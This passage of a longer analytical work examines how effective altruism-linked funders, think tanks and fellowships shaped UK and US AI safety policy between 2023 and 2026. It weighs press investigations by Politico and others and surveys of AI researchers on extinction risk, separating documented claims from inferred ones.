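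All of this was in public official reports, but the think tanks' access was less visible. In July the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) and the Centre for the Governance of AI, with academics and staff of DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, published a paper that explored licensing the most powerful models. CLTR then presented it at 10 Downing Street to senior officials and Sunak's special advisers on AI, according to an internal update obtained by Politico Europe. According to the same update, CLTR's head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, was about to start working one day a week in the science department. CLTR's main funder was Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund.

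CLTR also lobbied publicly. Its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023) praised the white paper for recognizing that foundation models might need different rules from AI made for a single sector. The extinction statement had given CLTR a new argument to use with officials, and the submission pointed to "heightened concern around societal-scale risks from AI" since March.

### What Politico Europe reported

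Laurie Clarke's investigation for Politico Europe appeared about a week after the taskforce named its partners. Clarke found that donors linked to effective altruism had funded three of the four partners, all except Trail of Bits. The Alignment Research Center had received $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, $3.25 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation. It had promised to return the FTX money. The Collective Intelligence Project had started with FTX money. Clarke also cited Open Philanthropy's funding of the Center for AI Safety, but reported only about half the total.

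The article also reported that Krueger had a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy for work on out-of-control AI, and that he supervised the doctoral research of Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had joined the science department in April. In June Clifford had told an effective altruism conference in London that anyone there who cared about AI safety should consider joining government, because of "a huge gap of knowledge and context on both sides". He also said that talk of an apocalypse rarely persuades policymakers.

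Clarke inferred from these ties, and from how quickly the government changed its tone, that people sympathetic to the movement had helped make existential risk a higher priority in British policy. Clarke also reported fears of regulatory capture. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, thought the word "frontier" helped the largest companies, because it suggested that only those building the most advanced models could advise on them.

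Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who were also worried about AI. Andrea Miotti of Conjecture, an AI safety company, said the movement's closeness to the AI companies had made part of it "very subservient" to them. Luke Kemp, a researcher affiliated with CSER, described a push to place people from existential risk groups in policymaking jobs. He said "we can't be trusted" to be fair regulators or scholars, given such deep connections to the bodies being regulated. Kemp's account is the article's best evidence of coordination because it describes a deliberate effort and comes from someone close to it.

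Clarke exaggerated in writing that effective altruists broadly want superintelligent AI "at all costs". The same article linked the movement to the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter.

In response, a government spokesperson disputed that the movement influenced AI policy and said that Clifford was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement". Krueger called himself "EA-adjacent". Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said that many of its grantees supported strong regulation over the industry's objections. Whittlestone shared the concern about companies dominating the discussion and said she had been asking for more independent experts at the summit. The Centre for the Governance of AI, OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

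### What The Citizens reported

The Citizens, an investigative journalism nonprofit, looked at Christiano, Clifford, Bengio and Krueger. It reported that DeepMind's co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Entrepreneur First, the investment company that Clifford co-founded and had taken a sabbatical from. Google had given about $10 million since 2016 to Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. Krueger had received about $2.3 million in grants from bodies linked to effective altruism. In 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, Christiano was advising the funder, working for OpenAI and sharing a house with Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy.

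The Christiano case is a real conflict of interest. The taskforce made the Alignment Research Center a partner while Christiano sat on the taskforce's board, and by 2023 Karnofsky was advising the center. But the conflict was not hidden, since Open Philanthropy published relationship disclosures about the grant, and The Citizens linked to them. The taskforce's report introduced Christiano without mentioning Open Philanthropy, so a reader relying only on the government would have missed the connection.

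The Citizens phrased most of its inferences as questions, such as what role Clifford's connections had played in his selection. It was less guarded in its introduction, where it said that the combined influence of large technology companies and effective altruism "makes clear" why far-off risks were on the summit's agenda. Its evidence on Bengio counts against this explanation, because he signed the pause letter despite Google's donations. The report does not discuss the three security officials on the board, who had their own reasons to worry about advanced AI.

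Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* brought the findings to more readers and said that Krueger had "personally received" the $2.3 million. That wording is misleading if the money was a research grant, since these usually pay for students, staff and equipment. The science department did not respond to questions about whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI or how its conflict-of-interest policy worked in practice. Neither version quotes a reply from any of the four.

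### Other reasons for the change in policy

Sunak was discussing existential risk with AI companies before the extinction statement came out. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that he and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic talked on 24 May about risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The company heads agreed to work with the taskforce, and by June their companies had promised it early or priority access to their models. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety are not known to have had such direct access to the prime minister. The companies may therefore well have done more than the nonprofits to bring the subject to Sunak personally, although all three companies had ties to effective altruism.

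Officials also did their own work on the risks of advanced AI, with the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) consulting experts from April to September. Haydn Belfield told Politico Europe that existential risk think tanks had been petitioning the government for years about pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. He doubted that they had become any better at it: "I just think the world’s gotten worse." On his account, the advocates had an influence over a much longer period than the spring of 2023, and world events explain the rest of the government's interest. The security services are another likely influence. The taskforce opened both of its progress reports with cyberattacks and biological threats, which would concern the head of GCHQ regardless of anyone's views on superintelligence.

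Britain wanted a diplomatic role too. At the May meeting Sunak described the country as "well placed to lead" international discussions on AI, and UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) quoted his hope of making it the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation. This ambition explains why Britain held a summit better than it explains why the summit was about safety, since one on AI in medicine or the workplace could have served it as well. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers as "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced the event soon after the extinction statement. The statement probably made it easier to choose safety as the topic.

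The government was also short of experienced staff. When Hogarth arrived in June, the science department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Rajkumar, who had three years of it. The taskforce measured its progress by adding up its researchers' experience, which reached 50 years in September and 150 by the end of October. It could not match the salaries at AI companies. Few people had tested AI models for dangerous abilities, and most of those who had worked for the companies or for nonprofits such as ARC Evals. A government in a hurry would have hired from this group even if no one had lobbied it.

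But the shortage of experts does not rule out the funders' influence. Britain drew on a small pool of experts, part of which probably existed because of Open Philanthropy's earlier grants. Donors could therefore have influenced which experts ministers found without ever speaking to a minister.

The advocates therefore probably influenced what the taskforce studied, and who did the work, more than they influenced the decision to act. The dates and documents suggest that the companies, the security officials and Sunak's own ambitions mattered at least as much to that decision as the advocates did.

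### Who went to Bletchley Park

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 46 organizations from academia and civil society that attended. They included the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, Open Philanthropy, the Alignment Research Center, CLTR and the Centre for the Governance of AI, as well as groups that worked mainly on present harms, such as the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The list also includes 40 companies and trade groups, half of them American by UKTN's count.

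The UK government's official background paper, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), had a similar mix of advisers. Bengio and Christiano commented on a draft, but so did Arvind Narayanan, who had criticized the pause letter for warning of "sci-fi" dangers.

Critics had seats at the summit, but these were worth less because the government had already said in September that it would concentrate on frontier AI. The taskforce's partners had more useful access, since they helped develop the research behind the demonstrations that delegates watched on the first day. The demonstrations covered misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Apollo Research had been working with the taskforce on loss of control.

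The AI Now Institute attended but later argued, citing Clarke's article, that talk of existential risk had "often eclipsed" the material harms of corporate control over AI.

### What the governments adopted

While PauseAI protested outside, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a joint text. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and of "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Six months earlier, the second phrase would have been more likely to appear in a safety researcher's paper than in a text signed by both China and the United States. The governments did not mention extinction, and they included bias, privacy and fairness among the issues they called "critically important".

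Comparing the outcome with what advocates had asked for in 2023 shows where they succeeded.

| Request | Who made it | Position after the summit |
|---|---|---|
| An international summit | PauseAI and 12 members of the European Parliament | Britain hosted one, and governments planned to meet again in 2024 |
| More public money for safety research | Future of Life Institute | Britain had committed £100 million in April, partly for safety |
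| Mandatory independent audits | Future of Life Institute | Governments endorsed safety testing but did not require it |
| National AI agencies | Future of Life Institute | Britain announced a research institute, not a regulator |
| Licenses for the most powerful models | Explored by CLTR, the Centre for the Governance of AI and their co-authors | Not in the Declaration |
| Control of computing power, and liability for harm | Future of Life Institute | Not in the Declaration |
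| A pause in training | Future of Life Institute, PauseAI | Not in the Declaration |
| A binding treaty | PauseAI | Not in the Declaration |

The governments adopted the requests that would increase their knowledge but not those that would have restrained the companies. Besides testing, they promised to support an international network of safety research and commissioned a scientific report on the risks. In securitization terms, they largely accepted that there was a threat but did not agree to any exceptional measure. The companies lost very little. This outcome is consistent with the fear of regulatory capture, but also with the caution about regulation that the UK government had expressed in March, before any of the advisers arrived.

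Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023) called the declaration "an important step forward" and welcomed the "particularly strong responsibility" it placed on developers. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reported that others wanted more specific commitments.

The taskforce's work continued in the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In 2026 the institute has more than 100 technical staff. Bengio is still on its advisory board, and Leung became its vice-chair in September. The institute tests the most powerful models before their release, and the government promised it another £120 million in October, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

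## Washington fellowships and the press investigations of late 2023

On 13 October 2023, a month after Politico Europe's article on the British taskforce, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Brendan Bordelon investigated effective altruism's presence in the city and traced Open Philanthropy's money to several think tanks and to fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. The article became a main source for American accusations that wealthy donors were steering AI policy.

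### How the fellowship worked

The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains specialists in AI and biotechnology and pays them while they work for the government or a think tank. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot described its origins in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He had helped launch Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019. There he found that technical experts were risky hires because they had no policy experience, and he knew of few programs that offered it.

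CSET's main funder, Open Philanthropy, agreed to try out a fellowship under its own name. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* records $2,869,940 awarded in January 2022 for the first cohort. Zwetsloot and his colleagues ran the program as consultants until Horizon could operate as a separate organization.

Fellows start with about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online. They then talk to possible hosts, and if a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon pays for one or two years of full-time work. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000, far less than AI companies paid.

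American law lets outside organizations pay people who work in government. Politico cited the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the basis for fellowships in both Congress and the agencies, while Axios' *Scoop* (2024) presented the act as a way to pay some executive branch officials. The practice is much older than Horizon. The original call for applicants, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, described such programs as "fairly common" in Washington and gave the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) as an example.

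By October 2023, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, whom Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on for AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows had worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for two congressional committees that handle AI bills.

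### The think tanks

Open Philanthropy gave far more to think tanks than it had spent on the first fellows. Politico's article lists the grants in this table up to May 2023. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* record the later grants.

| Recipient | Amount | Date | Use |
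|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | $55 million | Before its 2019 launch | Starting the center |
| CSET | $42 million | 2021 | Further support |
| First fellowship cohort | $2.9 million | January 2022 | Training and placements |
| RAND | $5.5 million | April 2023 | Research on risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | $10 million | May 2023 | Research on biosecurity |
| RAND | $10.5 million | October 2023 | Policy training, a graduate school, China studies, a research fund |
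| RAND | $2.5 million | 2024 | Policy training, a research fund |

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) also received several grants, including one in 2020 for work by Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced AI.

CSET depended on Open Philanthropy for almost all its money, so it had the most to lose by displeasing the funder. RAND, an old and much larger institution, had less to lose. But its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend Open Philanthropy's gifts at his discretion, and he had been CSET's founding director before joining the Biden White House.

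The article's best evidence of organized persuasion was an email from Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher. On 19 April 2023 he sent a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, another group of policy organizations, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He wrote that it was "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said Alstott had wanted secrecy because the document was unfinished.

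Hiday's explanation is only partly convincing, because Alstott had thought the proposal finished enough to show to 40 people who help write laws. But drafts often circulate privately, and Matheny argued for licensing openly, in testimony to the House Science Committee (2023) on 22 June and in The Washington Post.

### The conflict-of-interest argument

Critics feared that rules written with the help of these fellows and researchers would benefit AI companies to which Open Philanthropy had ties. The ties themselves are well documented:

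- Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. A year earlier, Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company.
- Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million, in 2021.
- Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, who runs the company. He also sat on OpenAI's board until 2021, as VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* noted.
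- Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grant-making on AI policy, was one of Anthropic's four directors.
- Matheny joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, in September 2023.

In October 2023, Muehlhauser, a director of Anthropic, recommended that Open Philanthropy give $10.5 million to RAND, whose head, Matheny, was a trustee of Anthropic. Open Philanthropy said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company, and RAND called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee" whose position it had reviewed for conflicts. Even without a financial interest, either man could still have felt loyalty to Anthropic.

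Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funders had policy interests. He described the fellowship as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher, thought licensing would benefit the companies because only a few firms could meet its requirements.

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that rules for the most advanced models would impose costs on rich companies and spare start-ups building less dangerous systems. Whether start-ups would be spared depends on where legislators set the threshold for the most advanced models. A high threshold would spare them at first, but could later stop them from catching up with companies that already had licenses.

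The companies also disagreed about licensing. Altman had asked Congress for it, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed it in June because it "looks like picking winners". Open Philanthropy's closest ties were to Anthropic, so Clark's position weakens the idea that its grantees promoted licenses on the company's behalf. The grant history also weakens that idea, because Open Philanthropy committed $55 million to CSET about two years before Anthropic existed, and its 2017 payment to OpenAI was a grant that bought no shares.

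Moskovitz owned part of Anthropic. He promised to put any returns into philanthropy and said he had invested for the same reason he gave grants, to make AI safer. If he kept that promise, laws that favored Anthropic would not make him richer, although his foundation would have more to spend on its causes.

### What Horizon and the others answered

Zwetsloot said the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon did not steer fellows toward particular offices. He told the Chronicle that Horizon refused money from donors who wanted to influence specific policies. Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied screening applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks from AI. Levine said Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in choosing the fellows, training them or finding them hosts, even before Horizon became independent.

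The early recruitment material makes the denial about screening hard to accept in full. *Apply to the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, another version of the call for applicants, listed "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's priorities in AI, biosecurity, and other global risks" among the main criteria. Politico found milder wording in a document from August 2022, which said the program would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also welcomed "ideological diversity" and did not require any particular worldview. People can care about a subject without holding a set view of it, but a program that selects for interest will probably attract many who do hold one. Horizon had dropped the wording from its website by October 2023.

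Heinrich's spokesperson said senior aides always supervised the senator's fellow, and Young's said the fellow in his office had little to do with AI. Blumenthal's would not say whether the former OpenAI employee was helping with the licensing plan. CSET claimed "complete and independent discretion" over its research, and CNAS said it took no institutional positions. Hiday said RAND's rules prevented any funder from influencing its findings.

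Levine and Zwetsloot also pointed to other groups that fund technology fellows in Congress, including AAAS and TechCongress. The comparison is partly fair, because Horizon did not invent the practice. But some other arrangements had drawn the same criticism. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, April 2022) discussed a Politico report that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid the salaries of White House science staff. Schmidt had large investments in AI companies.

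Horizon later funded some of the programs its defenders had compared it to. Tax filings summarized in Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* list $240,000 from Horizon to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. The sums are modest and both programs existed before Horizon, but the programs are no longer entirely separate from it.

Zwetsloot's better argument was that Congress needed more experts to avoid being "overpowered by corporate lobbying". He hoped that fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. Senator Ted Cruz, who later investigated such arrangements, agreed that Congress lacked expertise. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favorable assessment for donors, quotes him as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI.

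### Other investigations

The Washington Post reported in July on how Stanford and other elite universities became "fixated on the AI apocalypse". A week after Bordelon's article, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) covered organizations that had recently started in the city. Matsakis reported in Semafor that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million in total on preventing harm from future AI, and that the Center for AI Safety had registered its first federal lobbyist.

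Matsakis described the new think tanks as funded by people like Moskovitz, but her evidence supported that for only one of the three she discussed in detail. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got its money from Rethink Priorities, which Open Philanthropy had funded. Eric Gastfriend said he was paying for Americans for Responsible Innovation himself. The AI Policy Institute, the organization behind several of the 2023 polls, had started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance.

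In the American reporting, that anonymity is some of the best evidence of concealment. By October the institute had met about two dozen lawmakers, who could not have learned from public sources who was paying for the polls it showed them. Its head, Daniel Colson, had also been distancing himself from effective altruism, though he had once helped lead a project to start student groups for the movement at every college.

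In December, Politico reported that large technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, were funding key congressional staff in the AI debate. Stretton's complaint applied more directly to these companies because they would have to obey any new law. Horizon says it accepts no corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs.

Later that month Politico reported that RAND had played "key roles" in President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report on their work to the government, and owners of very large computing clusters to disclose them. Matheny had told RAND staff in October that its analyses had "informed" new export controls and a "key executive action" expected the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured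 influence*.

Matheny had a reason to make his colleagues' work sound important, but he said this before the order came out and to people who could have contradicted him. His statement is good evidence that RAND influenced the order, but much weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy did. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the Biden White House, so they already had contacts and views there when RAND received the 2023 grants. The order's reporting rules were also much weaker than the licensing both men wanted.

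### How Congress responded

In late December 2023, Politico reported that members of Congress had warned a federal science agency over an AI grant to the think tank RAND.

Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, began the larger inquiry the next summer. He wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the Departments of Commerce and Transportation, and the National Science Foundation, asking for lists of staff who worked there under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The White House had announced that agencies had completed every action due within 180 days of the executive order, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz suspected that staff on outside payrolls had done much of the work.

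Cruz's letter to the foundation, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, raised a real transparency problem. Agencies do not have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office, so outsiders cannot easily find out how many there are or who pays for them. But Cruz concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside. His examples were Schmidt, who no longer ran Google, and Moskovitz, who had left Facebook and was giving money through a foundation. Neither example showed a company paying anyone. The headline of the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* made the same unsupported inference.

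Cruz also described the assignments as free for the agencies. But he mentions in his letter that the foundation had asked Congress for money to support 1,630 such positions. A person can therefore work in government under the act without an outside donor covering the cost.

Cruz later asked the Justice Department to examine whether groups including Britain's Centre for the Governance of AI should have registered as foreign agents, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). He objected that the center had lobbied American officials and helped host an AI policy conference in San Francisco.

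### "Took over" and "infiltrated"

Politico's October headline that AI safety advocates had taken over Washington went much further than its reporting. Bordelon had found more than a dozen fellows, three well-funded think tanks and a private licensing proposal. This was considerable access for a young cause, but Congress had passed no licensing law, and the offices that hosted fellows also heard from companies, civil rights groups and their own staff. In 2024, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a campaign led by IBM and Meta that had already led key lawmakers to soften their warnings about AI, including Ted Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement. If safety advocates had really taken over Washington in October, they would probably not have lost their advantage so quickly.

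"Network" is more accurate, because the same people moved between the funder, the think tanks and the White House. But the word can mean either people who know each other or people who act on a common plan, and readers may take evidence of the first as proof of the second. The article encouraged the more sinister reading with words such as "web" and "fixated", and with quotations such as Suresh Venkatasubramanian's remark about "planting various people in various places".

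Later writers made the claim stronger without adding much evidence. Four days after Bordelon's article, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". Bordelon had not used the word "covertly", and had taken much of his information about the fellows from Horizon's own website. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) based its account on Bordelon's article, and The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* relied on Politico to describe RAND's part in the executive order.

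Cruz's letter cited "reasonable concerns" that fellows were serving their funders, and its only footnote for them was to Bordelon's article. He cited the New York Post, which had written of a movement "secretly placing followers" in the White House, for Moskovitz's role in paying agency staff. In November 2025 the Washington Examiner quoted Stretton's 2023 remark again without saying it was two years old. A reader of all five might think several investigators had reached the same conclusion independently, when much of the evidence came from one reporter.

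### Which claims the evidence supports

The table sorts the main American claims by the three parts of the orchestration charge. A claim is marked "unsupported" if the accusers produced no evidence for it, though it may still be true.

| Part of the charge | Documented | Inferred | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Alstott privately gave a licensing plan to about 40 congressional staff | Fellows advanced a shared agenda in the offices where they worked | Open Philanthropy or Horizon told fellows what to put in bills |
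| Money | Open Philanthropy paid for the first fellows and gave CSET and RAND tens of millions of dollars | The grants made Congress pay more attention to long-term risks | Donors and grantees wanted rules that would enrich OpenAI or Anthropic |
| Concealment | Alstott asked for secrecy, and the AI Policy Institute did not name its first donors | Open Philanthropy used Horizon to hide its own role | Open Philanthropy ran the fellowship in secret |

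David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, inferred that Open Philanthropy was hiding behind Horizon. He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff through a foundation that seemed independent, and he wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". A member of Congress who met a Horizon fellow might well not have known about Open Philanthropy. But Open Philanthropy named the first fellows and their hosts on its grant page, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide them.

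The inference about attention is the most plausible of the three. Venkatasubramanian argued that Congress gives any technology "one shot" before it moves on, so advisers who shape Congress's first impression may have more influence than their number alone would give them. Showing this would require comparing offices that had fellows with similar offices that did not, which none of the investigations tried to do.

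None of these claims shows that the signatories of the 2023 statements were insincere. Bordelon connected the extinction statement to the fellows through Open Philanthropy's grants to the Center for AI Safety, but the fellows' work in Congress is not evidence of why, for example, a professor in Toronto signed the statement. It is better evidence of what happened afterwards, when legislators looking for someone to explain the warning often found people the same funder had supported.

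### What has come to light since

Neither Levine nor Zwetsloot would tell Politico in 2023 how much Horizon still received from Open Philanthropy. Tax filings have since given a partial answer. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* counts $30.1 million in grants from 2022 to 2024, of which at least $11.8 million, or 39%, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Another $14 million, nearly half the total, came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money for other donors, so its original source is unclear from the filings.

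In 2025, Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that he did so to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The transfer largely removes the suspicion of personal profit. It also gives the charity, whose founders pay for AI policy work, much more to give away if Anthropic does well.

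The same article used government records to show how Matheny had brought Ben Buchanan from CSET into the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, paid for his White House work. In that job, he helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Anthropic supports those limits, but its letter urging the government to keep them dates from 2025, well after Buchanan had worked on them. The Examiner conceded that ties to CSET did not mean its donors had dictated anyone's opinions. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

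By November 2025, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows. One Republican host, Senator Jim Banks, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that some fellows doubted both export controls and effective altruism. Some fellows have also published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

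Horizon kept growing after the investigations. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate*, a job advertisement from early 2026, reports more than 80 fellows since 2022 and a planned cohort of 35 that year, the largest yet. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists the Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, among the places where past fellows have worked. Horizon has since invited applications from people who can start by August 2027.

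## Scientists' own warnings and assessments, 2023 to 2026

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio gave the 2023 statements much of their authority, and each explained that spring why he had changed his mind. Researchers also surveyed thousands of their colleagues about the risk, and governments commissioned an international scientific report. This evidence helps show how much support the warning had among scientists outside the campaigns.

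### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

The New York Times reported on 1 May 2023, four weeks before the extinction statement, that Hinton had left Google after about ten years. He told the newspaper he had once thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", and said, "Obviously, I no longer think that." He wrote on Twitter that he had left so he could discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had acted very responsibly.

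Hinton had not signed the pause letter. He told Reuters in May that he shared its signatories' fear for humanity's existence but thought stopping research was "utterly unrealistic". He rejected the Future of Life Institute's main demand a few weeks before he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he was repeating a script.

Bengio did sign the pause letter. On his blog in April, he cited an "unexpected acceleration" in AI and wrote, "I probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago". At the end of May he told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work. In these remarks, both men discussed the two texts and the state of AI but said little about the organizations behind the texts.

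Bengio is less independent of the people behind the statements. The institute consulted him on the pause letter, he had been signing its texts since 2015, and David Krueger, who proposed the extinction statement, had been his doctoral student. But Bengio had known such people for years without sounding an alarm. The technology changed between 2022 and 2023, so ChatGPT and GPT-4 explain his timing better than his contacts do.

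The long silence of other academics is weak evidence that they saw no danger. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, recalls that academics at the 2017 Asilomar conference were averse to speculating about the future because their field had earned a reputation for overpromising and they had learned to stick to rigorous results. The essay adds that less speculation is needed now because many of the capabilities already exist.

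AI researchers disagree widely about the risk, so the views of two famous converts do not show what researchers in general think. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who puts it close to zero.

### What a list of signatures leaves out

A signature list shows who agreed, but not how many people the organizers asked or how many refused. The invented numbers below show three ways an organizer could collect 350 signatures.

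| Approached | Signed | Refused | Never answered | Signed, as a share of those approached | Signed, as a share of those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 350 | 350 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 350 | 6,650 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 7,000 | 350 | 350 | 6,300 | 5% | 50% |

Newspapers would print the same list of 350 names in all three cases. In the second case, experts overwhelmingly rejected the statement. In the third, nobody can tell what most experts thought, because 6,300 people may have disagreed, been busy, or taken the email for spam. Even the first case proves little if the organizer picked 700 people who seemed likely to agree.

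This kind of selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended a discussion of the subject at Harvard. Before the discussion, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar was around 50%. The median was 5% among AI researchers who answered a nearly identical question in 2023. Self-selection probably explains much of the gap, although the wording differed slightly and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

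Newer lists of signatories have the same problem. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The count alone doesn't show what share of employees signed, since 1,171 people would be a majority of a workforce of 2,000 but a small minority of one of 20,000.

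The 2023 lists could still show that some serious scientists believed the warning, because a few dozen eminent names are enough for that.

### The large survey of 2023

Surveys do report how many people the organizers approached. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) conducted the survey for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in October 2023. They invited everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues. They had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. The invitation described the subject only vaguely, so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to reply, and offered $50 for taking part.

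Each respondent asked about extinction saw one of three versions of the question. All three covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so the answers are not estimates of extinction alone.

| What would cause it | Median, 2022 (answers) | Median, 2023 (answers) | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% (149) | 5% (1,321) | 16.2% |
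| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% (162) | 10% (661) | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | Not asked | 5% (655) | 14.4% |

The 2022 column is the most useful for judging the campaigns because Grace and colleagues ran that survey between June and August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and either statement. A year later, after months of headlines about extinction, the medians were the same. On a related question, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes fell from 48% to 38%. The 2023 campaigns therefore did not create researchers' concern and do not seem to have increased it, though the earlier letters may have contributed.

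The survey supports the extinction statement more than the pause letter. When Grace and colleagues asked what speed of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. But 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and 68% thought good outcomes from AI surpassing people at every task were more likely than bad ones. A researcher with all these views could sign the extinction statement but would have some reservations about signing the pause letter.

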